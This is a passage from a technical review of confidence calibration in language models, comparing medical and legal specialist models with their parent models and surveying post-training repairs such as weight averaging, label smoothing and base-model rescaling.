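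Among the medical models in the same tests, ECE differed much more between families than between BioMistral and its parent. Average ECE was 0.048 for BioMedGPT-LM and 0.090 for Meditron 7B. BioMistral's was three times BioMedGPT-LM's, although both models trained on PubMed articles after chat training. Labrak and colleagues suspect that the Llama and Mistral starting models were already calibrated differently. They didn't test Llama 2, so it's unclear from these figures whether training on journal articles improved the calibration of BioMedGPT-LM or Meditron. Both were also less accurate than BioMistral in English, and an inaccurate model can still have a low ECE if it spreads its probability evenly across the answers.

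### A scoring rule that reverses the ranking

A later comparison is less kind to BioMistral, or kinder, depending on the arithmetic. Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, gave models 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts to label as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. These labels are three to five tokens long, which leaves two common ways to score them. One adds up the log-probabilities of a label's tokens:

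$$S(\ell) = \sum_{t=1}^{T_\ell} \log p(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_{<t}).$$

Here $w_t$ is token $t$ of label $\ell$, and $T_\ell$ is the number of tokens in it. The other divides this sum by $T_\ell$. In both cases, the researchers then converted the five scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.

The table averages ECE over two prompts and three levels of numerical precision.

| Model | ECE, summed score | ECE, score per token |
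|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.290 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 0.237 | 0.096 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, base | 0.116 | 0.129 |

The first two models almost swap places, although the choice of rule changed their accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Suppose two labels have four tokens each, and the summed score gives them 90% and 10%, a ratio of nine to one. Dividing the scores by four reduces the ratio to $9^{1/4} = 1.73$, and the favoured label falls to 63%. The division therefore works much like a temperature of three to five. The temperatures that best corrected the summed scores were 2.2 to 4.6 for the Instruct model and 1.3 to 1.7 for BioMistral, so the division roughly corrects the Instruct model and probably leaves BioMistral underconfident. Rasmussen and Qin raise this possibility but did not test it by fitting temperatures under both rules.

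The summed score is the better guide here because it reflects the probabilities the model gives to the five labels. By that measure, BioMistral was much closer to the base model than to the Instruct model, as one would expect if journal training had undone some of BioMistral's chat training.

But the Instruct model in this study is version 0.3, while BioMistral came from version 0.1. The prompts also favoured BioMistral, because an automated search chose them by how well BioMistral did on 100 test examples, and one of the two was the search's best prompt for calibration. We therefore can't attribute either the ranking or its reversal to medical text.

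### Facts, jargon and scans

Other studies compare medical models with general models that differ from them in several ways at once. Their results conflict, but differences in how the models were trained explain most of the conflict.

The most favourable result for medical models comes from a test of short factual statements. In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 3,000 statements from a large medical database, such as a claim that a given drug is unsuitable for a given condition, and asked models whether each was true. Meditron 7B and another medical model, Me-LLaMA 13B, were better calibrated than the general open-weight models. Meditron was still overconfident when its confidence was between 40% and 80%, while Me-LLaMA's confidence closely matched its accuracy above 50%.

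The medical models were also more accurate, getting 82% and 83% of the statements right, while the general open-weight families averaged between 59% and 71%. Three quarters of the statements were false, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored 75%. The general models did not include Llama 2, Meditron's base model, and several were much smaller than the medical models.

"Overconfident" also seems to have an unusual meaning in these results. The confidence scale runs below 50% on a question with two answers, which makes sense only if it measures the probability that a statement is true. A model that gives false statements a 45% chance of being true would count as overconfident on this scale, although it would be answering "false" with only 55% confidence. Meditron may have overestimated how likely medical claims were to be true without being too confident in its answers.

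*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) compared UltraMedical with a general model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on two tasks built from patients' records. The models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options, then judge whether a term was jargon that a layperson would struggle with. UltraMedical was less accurate on both tasks. It scored 74.1% on definitions, against 76.1% for Llama, a difference small enough to be chance, and 53.1% on jargon, against 58.8%. Its calibration curves also showed more overconfidence than Llama's.

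The errors on the second task explain why. UltraMedical alone got 368 terms wrong, and 367 of these were ordinary terms, such as "tablet" and "addiction", that it called jargon. Its average margin between the two answers on these errors corresponds to a confidence of about 95%. The Instruct model's own errors went the other way, calling jargon ordinary, with an average margin corresponding to about 84%. UltraMedical apparently had a strong bias towards calling words in a medical record technical, which exam-style fine-tuning could easily produce.

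UltraMedical's developers report no continued pretraining, so its overconfidence is evidence about fine-tuning, not about the tone of medical journals. It is still an imperfect test of fine-tuning, because it is unclear which model UltraMedical started from. Keng and Sun describe it as a fine-tuned version of the Instruct model, and its model card's metadata lists the same starting point, but in the card's description Tsinghua C3I Lab names plain Llama 3.1 8B as the foundation. If UltraMedical started from the Instruct model, the comparison shows what the medical training added to Meta's post-training. If it started from the base model, the two models had separate post-training, and the comparison can't show how either one's training changed the base model. Keng and Sun acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning. They tried to train a controlled version, but the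 results weren't good enough to use.

Medical image models are even weaker evidence. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested four models on 1,179 questions about scans and other medical images, and asked the models how confident they were.

| Model | Type | ECE, stated confidence (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 44.28 | 0.49 |
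| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 32.70 | 0.56 |
| Molmo | General | 27.68 | 0.52 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.62 | 0.50 |

Du and colleagues contrast LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggest that fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. But the two models have different designs and makers, which could also explain the gap. LLaVA-NeXT is a closer match because it, like LLaVA-Med, uses a Mistral 7B language model, and the gap narrows from 17 points to 12 when it replaces Molmo in the comparison. MedVLM-R1, another medical model, had the lowest expected calibration error of the four. It was trained with reinforcement learning, so the training method may matter more than the field. None of the four models' stated confidence was much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

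### The missing legal measurement

There seem to be no published calibration results for a legal specialist model. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), the study of federal court cases described earlier, tested only general-purpose models.

SaulLM would be easy to measure because Colombo and colleagues released both a base and an instruction-tuned version. A researcher could test Mistral 7B, SaulLM-7B and SaulLM-7B-Instruct on MMLU's roughly 1,500 professional law questions. Comparing Mistral 7B with SaulLM-7B would show the combined effect of legal text and instruction data. Comparing SaulLM-7B with SaulLM-7B-Instruct would show the effect of supervised fine-tuning alone, because the team skipped preference fine-tuning after early experiments with it brought no meaningful improvement.

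SaulLM-7B was trained on a mix of legal text and instruction data, so if it turned out to be much more overconfident than Mistral 7B, either or both could be the cause. The result would be easier to interpret if SaulLM-7B stayed well calibrated, because the simplest explanation would be that neither had done any harm.

SaulLM's raw corpus could also be used to study finance, because it included five billion tokens from EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Continuing a known base model's pretraining on those filings alone would produce a finance model that differs from the base only in its additional training text.

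### Comparing each specialist with its own parent

Researchers have already had to correct one set of conclusions about medical AI that rested on loose comparisons. By 2024, developers routinely reported that continued pretraining made models better at medical exams. Jeong and colleagues tested this by comparing each medical model with the exact model its developers had started from.

They also chose the best prompt for each model separately. For each set of questions, they generated ten prompt formats, added a standard one, generated ten sets of solved examples, and tried all 110 combinations on separate validation questions. They kept any format recommended by a medical model's developers and, in those cases, varied only the examples. This matters because a prompt that suits one model often doesn't suit another, and the developers of a new model tend to write prompts that suit theirs.

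Finally, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times, recalculated the difference in accuracy each time, and counted the comparison as a tie if the middle 95% of those differences included zero. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral consistently beat its parent, and both models were fairly weak. Using one fixed prompt for every model and ignoring chance made medical training look more useful than it was.

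*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), the later extension, reached much the same conclusion with ten medical models. It added questions about real clinical notes, such as whether a patient has asthma. On those, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the task itself, the medical ones led by an average of only 1.6 percentage points on exam-style questions and had no advantage on clinical notes.

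Both studies measured accuracy but not calibration. A medical model that loses accuracy can look more overconfident than its parent model for that reason alone, and a reader could wrongly blame the tone of the medical text it was trained on. The accuracy losses may come from forgetting. The small accuracy gains suggest that continued pretraining often changes a model only slightly, in which case it is unlikely to change confidence much.

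The method also works for calibration with one change. Researchers should choose each model's prompt by its accuracy on the validation questions, because choosing it by ECE would remove the difference they want to measure. They could then resample the questions to get a confidence interval for the difference between models in average confidence minus accuracy. BioMistral's two-point improvement has no such interval, so some of its six wins might be ties.

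### Two corpora that differ only in their hedges

Comparing these models can't separate the effect of the tone of specialist text from the effect of its facts, because developers train the models on both at once. An experiment could separate them by training two copies of one base model on the same medical documents, one copy on a version with hedges and the other on a version without.

Editors should change only the well-established statements in the documents, so that the plain version is true and the hedged version is merely too cautious. For example, "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" would become "Amoxicillin appears to be a penicillin" in the hedged corpus. Disputed claims would stay the same in both corpora, because deleting "may" from "the drug may reduce mortality" produces a different and possibly false claim. The editors would also remove exam questions, FAQ pages and any other text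 in which an answer follows a question.

The base model should not have been trained to answer questions during mid-training. Olmo 3 would suit because its developers released checkpoints from earlier in training. Each corpus would need several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

The researchers would then test every model on two sets of medical questions, one about facts stated in the documents and one about facts missing from them. The second set would show whether a model carries a confident tone over to things it never learned. For both sets, the researchers would measure token probability, count hedges and boosters in free-text replies, and record how often the model declined to answer. They would then give all the models identical chat training, with the same examples in the same order, and repeat the measurements after supervised fine-tuning and again after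 preference fine-tuning.

For token probability, let $g$ be average confidence minus accuracy. The effect of tone is

$$D = g_{\text{plain}} - g_{\text{hedged}},$$

measured once before chat training and once after. The gaps in this table are invented, in percentage points, to show how to interpret the main possibilities.

| Gap before, hedged and plain | D before | Gap after, hedged and plain | D after | Interpretation |
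|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 8 | 3 and 11 | 8 | Text sets confidence, and chat training preserves it |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 25 and 25 | 0 | Chat training sets confidence |
| 1 and 9 | 8 | 24 and 25 | 1 | Text sets confidence, but chat training overrides it |
| 2 and 5 | 3 | 18 and 30 | 12 | Chat training amplifies what the text began |

Given the evidence from base models, the second row is the most likely result for token probability. The result for wording could easily match a different row, because a model that imitates its training text should pick up the hedges in it even if its probabilities stay the same.

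With 4,000 questions and accuracy around 60%, chance would typically move $D$ by about one point, so an effect of three or four points would be detectable. At BioMistral's scale, each run would take at most 640 processor-hours, so three runs on each corpus would take at most 3,840. At the rates Labrak and colleagues give, this would cost a modest €2,800 or so on a French public supercomputer, or about $15,700 from a commercial provider, excluding text editing and chat training. If $D$ were close to zero, the reason might be that three billion tokens were too few. Repeating the experiment with 30 billion, the size of SaulLM-7B's legal corpus, would cost about ten times as much.

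## Altering one training stage and watching the result

Researchers have changed parts of training and measured confidence afterwards, which comes closer to showing cause than comparing finished models does. Most altered post-training or corrected its results, and very few altered the pretraining text. Nobody seems to have compared models trained on hedged and unhedged versions of the same medical text.

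### Mixing the base and chat models

A chat model has the same parameters as its base model, with different values, so one can take a weighted average of the two. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this for several models. In its simplest form, the mixture is

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{chat}},$$

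where $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the chat model. The main results use a variant that follows a curve between the two models instead of a straight line. No further training is necessary.

They first measured how much post-training had changed calibration on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last column adds the chat model's accuracy to its ECE. This sum equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

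| Model | Base: accuracy (%) | Base: ECE | Chat: accuracy (%) | Chat: ECE | Chat: average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2 | 0.07 | 14.2 | 0.66 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 0.02 | 29.8 | 0.64 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 0.02 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 0.04 | 47.8 | 0.48 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 0.06 | 28.1 | 0.33 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 | 0.04 | 32.8 | 0.47 | 80 |
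| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 0.06 | 43.1 | 0.45 | 88 |

The chat version of Gemma 3 27B averaged about 96% confidence but got fewer than half the questions right. Its accuracy had fallen slightly, so better answers can't explain the extra confidence.

Mixing even a small share of the base model's weights into a chat model greatly improved its calibration. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, a mixture of 90% chat weights and 10% base weights for Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.074, against 0.198 for the chat model, and was just as accurate. On GPQA, a mixture with 70% chat weights reduced ECE from 0.320 to 0.065. It also answered 33.0% of questions correctly, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the chat model. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the lead over the base model could be chance.

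Averaging the chat model's weights with those of its base model partly reversed the changes made in post-training and lowered the model's confidence. This is good evidence that those changes had raised it. But averaging partly reverses every stage at once, so it can't show which stage was responsible. It might also lower confidence for reasons unrelated to the base model. Averaging two chat models made from the same base model would help test this.

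The method's drawback is that mixtures closer to the base model follow instructions less well and produce more toxic text.

### Softer targets in supervised fine-tuning

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the target for each token of a sample answer is 100%. Label smoothing lowers this target slightly and spreads the difference over the whole vocabulary. With a smoothing rate $\beta$ and a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, the target for token $k$ is

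$$q_k = \begin{cases} 1-\beta+\beta/K & \text{if } k \text{ is the token in the sample answer} \\ \beta/K & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the target for the sample token is just over 90%. Giving it 99% would increase the loss.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral base models on Tülu 3 instruction data, with and without label smoothing. Smoothing lowers the target probability of each token in a sample answer below 1. Ordinary fine-tuning made calibration on MMLU much worse, while smoothing reduced this effect and barely changed accuracy. Both versions of each model used the same examples, so the difference must come from the targets. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore make a model overconfident without any human ratings, partly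 because it trains the model to give every sample answer full probability.

Smoothing worked well in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but had much less effect in the 3-billion and 1-billion ones. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that small models with large vocabularies can only become so overconfident, so there is little overconfidence for smoothing to prevent. This can't be a firm limit, since Gemma 3 1B also has a large vocabulary and had the highest ECE in the table above.

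### Preference collapse, and fine-tuning to reverse it

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame preference fine-tuning. If $y_w$ is the preferred reply to a prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one, they define preference collapse as

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)+\pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a reply and $P$ is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. A model that gives 99% of the probability to a reply that 70% of people prefer has collapsed in this sense. They suggest that the habit carries over to exams, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, right or wrong. This would explain the overconfidence, but their main evidence that the habit carries over is the overconfidence itself.

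To reverse it, they fine-tuned four chat models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA (a set of school science questions). They tested the models on other questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a science exam that was not in the training data. They tried label smoothing as an alternative. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE).

| Chat model | Exam mixture: before | Smoothing | New fine-tuning | ARC: before | Smoothing | New fine-tuning |
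|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.122 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.112 | 0.042 |

The improvement in the table came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer letters. Xiao and colleagues call their method calibration-aware fine-tuning, but they left the calibration term out of this version because adding it made little difference. As in the Qwen3 4B experiment described earlier, next-token training on exam questions made a model better calibrated on exam questions.

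The ARC results are safer evidence than those on the exam mixture. In another version, which also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, the Tülu model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83% on the mixture but by only two points on ARC. Such a large gain from 3,000 questions may mean that some test questions were very similar to the training questions.

Vicuna's result also fits poorly with the preference-collapse explanation. Xiao and colleagues list it as an RLHF model, but its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. If that is right, Vicuna became overconfident without any preference training of its own.

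### Correcting the chat model with a base model

Other researchers leave the chat model as it is and use a base model to correct its confidence. The method of Luo, Wang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, has five steps:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions of the kind users will ask.
2. Record the probability that the base model gives to each answer letter, and do the same for the chat model.
3. Discard every question on which the two models favour different letters.
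4. On the remaining questions, find the temperature $T$ that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's.
5. Apply that temperature to the chat model's probabilities on all future questions.

In step 4, "closest" means the lowest average Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i(T)},$$

where $p_i$ is the base model's probability for option $i$ and $q_i(T)$ is the chat model's after scaling. Suppose both models choose B on a question about drug doses. The base model gives B 60% and the chat model gives it 95%, and each splits the rest evenly among the other three options. B is then 4.5 times as likely as each alternative for the base model and 57 times as likely for the chat model. The temperature that reduces 57 to 4.5 is $\ln 57/\ln 4.5$, or about 2.7, and it lowers the chat model's confidence to 60%.

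Step 3 is needed because disagreements between the two models push the temperature too high. Suppose the chat model's top answer is B, but the base model ranks C highest and gives B only 15%. The best fit is then an infinite temperature, because the chat model's probability for B can never drop below 25%.

On MedMCQA, the method reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070. It also worked after each stage of the Tülu 3 recipe, including DPO, which had raised ECE sharply. Corrected ECE was 0.046 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.054 after DPO and 0.060 after reinforcement learning. The corrected Brier scores were nearly identical across the three stages, at 0.213, 0.212 and 0.212. DPO had therefore inflated the model's confidence on these medical questions without making it noticeably harder to tell which answers were right.

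This method is simple for multiple-choice questions, but most people ask chatbots open questions. *BaseCal* extends it to free-text answers. The chat model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question. The table shows ECE before and after applying BaseCal.

| Chat model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD | MMLU |
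|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 → 0.031 | 0.453 → 0.246 | 0.526 → 0.296 | 0.107 → 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 → 0.112 | 0.556 → 0.316 | 0.601 → 0.322 | 0.257 → 0.039 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212 → 0.027 | 0.440 → 0.230 | 0.446 → 0.213 | 0.247 → 0.047 |

Running a second model takes extra compute, so *BaseCal* also has a version that needs less. It trains a linear formula to convert the chat model's final internal activity into what the base model's would have been, then calculates confidence from the result. This worked nearly as well, with an average ECE of 0.186 across all the tests, against 0.164 for the full method. It also worked on question sets the formula had not been trained on. The chat model must therefore still contain much of the base model's information about uncertainty, even though its own probabilities don't reflect it.

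### What a successful repair shows about the cause

A correction applied after chat training can reduce overconfidence whatever its cause. Suppose a base model with no chat training had learned from textbooks to be 80% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. A fitted temperature could lower its confidence to 60%, and so could fine-tuning on exam answers. The success of temperature scaling or of Xiao and colleagues' method is therefore weak evidence about where the overconfidence came from.

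Weight averaging and *BaseCal* are better evidence because they depend on the base model. If the base model were as overconfident as the chat model, using its probabilities would not help. The success of both methods shows that the base model had a better signal and that the signal is still usable after chat training. It doesn't show that chat training was the only cause of the overconfidence.

One reason is that taking confidence from the base model reduced the calibration error but didn't eliminate it. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, ECE was still between 0.21 and 0.32. Some of that error may come from the method, because the base model was scoring another model's answers, and easily predicted words raise the average probability. But the chat model's post-training can't be responsible for all of it, since the probabilities came from a model without that training.

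The GPT-4o result is even less informative about where overconfidence comes from. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo, Wang and colleagues used three small base models from other companies as references. Each reduced GPT-4o's ECE to between 0.070 and 0.080. Unrelated base models can therefore be a good reference for medical exam questions, but this doesn't show how well calibrated GPT-4o was before its own post-training.

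A repair also can't show whether training stages interact. Chat training might inflate confidence more in a model pretrained mostly on textbooks than in one pretrained mostly on journals. Going back to the base model would remove the inflation in both cases without showing that the textbooks contributed to it.

### Professional questions and wording

The medical exam results are the clearest test of these repairs on professional questions. Xiao and colleagues included MedMCQA in their mixture, and Hu and colleagues used an exam with law and health sections, but both report only pooled results. Leng and colleagues' corrected reward, described earlier, reduced stated confidence on professional subjects taken together. There seem to be no separate results for law or finance.

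A patient also would not notice most of these repairs. The methods that borrow a base model's confidence adjust the chat model's confidence score but don't change its reply. If the chat model writes "The maximum dose is 40 mg" and the corrected confidence is 55%, the patient still reads the same unqualified sentence unless the developer displays the score or uses it to decide when the chatbot should decline to answer.

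Weight averaging and fine-tuning can change a model's replies, but neither study counted hedges, so they don't show whether the models hedged more. Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning made models much less confident in their multiple-choice exam answers without making them much less appealing as assistants. When GPT-4 compared replies from before and after the fine-tuning, it chose the new ones between 46% and 62% of the time.

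*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that adds a hedge to each claim in a model's own answers, matched to the model's confidence in that claim, and then fine-tunes the model on the result. The choice of hedges draws on research into how people interpret such phrases. The method is designed to change the wording and leave the answers themselves unchanged, so it addresses the half of the problem that temperature scaling does not.

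Matching hedges to the model's own confidence works poorly when that confidence is too high. A model that was 95% sure of the 30-day court deadline would learn to state it with hardly any doubt. Developers could try correcting the probabilities first, then choosing hedges to match.

### The few experiments on pretraining

No published experiment seems to have added hedges to ordinary pretraining text, removed its question-answer pairs, or changed its share of medical or legal writing, and then measured calibration in the finished chat model. Several studies are similar, but each changed something other than these features.

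The best controlled of them changed the training objective and kept the text. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a special "I don't know" token to Mistral 7B and continued its pretraining on a billion tokens of ordinary text. Whenever the model's favourite next token was wrong, part of the target moved from the correct token to the new one. The share that moved was

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{favourite}}}\right).$$

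If the text reads "21 days" but the model gives "30" a probability of 60% and "21" only 20%, a third of the target probability moves to the "I don't know" token. Training also penalises the model for giving that token probability when the model's most probable token is correct.

On TriviaQA, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 52.0% to 72.5%, and the model gave almost as many right answers as before. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, the share rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the model attempted only about a quarter of the questions and gave 42% fewer right answers. Continued training on the same kind of text with the ordinary objective left the shares almost unchanged (52.2% and 35.2%). A model can therefore learn to abstain during pretraining, without chat examples or human ratings, if the objective rewards it. This supports the earlier argument that ordinary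 text prediction does little to reward abstaining.

*It's All Training* (2026) changed the text instead, training models entirely on synthetic questions and answers based on Wikipedia and similar sources, with no separate post-training. For a fifth of the factual questions, the target answer was a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The largest model declined to describe 20% of subjects from its training articles and 67% of subjects from other articles. It had apparently learned to decline more often when a subject was unfamiliar, whereas the model in Kalai and colleagues' proof abstains at random.

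This shows that a model can learn to say "I don't know" without a separate post-training stage, though the training text looked so much like chat data that the distinction between stages hardly matters. It doesn't show how much the refusals contributed, because that would require training the same model without them. A web-trained chat model with a similar number of active parameters declined to answer on only 7% of the unfamiliar subjects, but 81% of its checkable claims about them were right. It may have learned more about them in training.

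Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text, except that they replaced most names of people, places and organisations with placeholders for one model in each pair. When both had to answer from retrieved passages, the model trained without names abstained on 19% of Natural Questions, against 11% for the other, and was more accurate. They report that it was better calibrated too. But they fine-tuned both models for each test and also removed names from that model's fine-tuning examples, so pretraining wasn't the only difference. Replacing names also removed facts from the text rather than a confident tone.

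In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference material, then gave them all the same supervised fine-tuning. Mixtures that produced more confident base models also tended to produce more confident fine-tuned ones. The average correlation was about 0.67 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.41 for models with a billion. Some of the effect of pretraining data on confidence therefore seems to remain after fine-tuning, though the correlation was weaker in the larger models.

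A correlation between the models' confidence before and after fine-tuning doesn't show how large the effect of the pretraining text is. Suppose the nine base models have average confidences between 40% and 48%, and fine-tuning raises them to between 88% and 90% in the same order. The correlation could be close to 1, but fine-tuning would have added more than 40 points to each model, and the choice of pretraining text would account for a final difference of only two points.

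Fan and colleagues also report that strict filtering for educational web pages can preserve accuracy while making calibration worse. This result comes closest to testing whether textbook-like writing causes overconfidence. But they measure calibration by whether models are more confident on the exams where they are more accurate, so a model that was 30 points overconfident on every exam would get a perfect score.

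The closest evidence on wording comes from the model trained only on Classical Chinese. Chen and colleagues found that it expressed doubt in 8.3% of its replies to familiar questions and 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what a user would want, though they call the difference only suggestive. As training continued, the model got better at distinguishing real historical events from invented ones, but it didn't hedge more often on unfamiliar questions. Japanese models in the same study almost never hedged. These results fit the idea that models inherit their hedging habits from text, but they compare whole literatures.

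### What the imbalance does to the evidence

Repairs to post-training outnumber experiments on pretraining text largely because they need fewer resources. Averaging two models requires no training, and Luo and colleagues' method needs only some unlabelled questions. Testing a change to pretraining text means training at least two models on billions of tokens, then giving each the same chat training.

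Experiments that alter only post-training make the case for it look stronger than it is. Suppose unhedged pretraining text adds 5 points to a chat model's excess confidence and post-training adds 20. Researchers who alter only post-training will repeatedly find the 20 points but never the 5. Even many successful fixes to post-training therefore don't show that pretraining contributes nothing.

The imbalance matters least for token probability, because researchers have measured many base models directly and usually found them well calibrated. This limits how much excess confidence pretraining could have added on its own. The imbalance matters much more for wording and for the habit of answering, because few comparable measurements of base models exist. The two-corpus experiment proposed earlier would test both.
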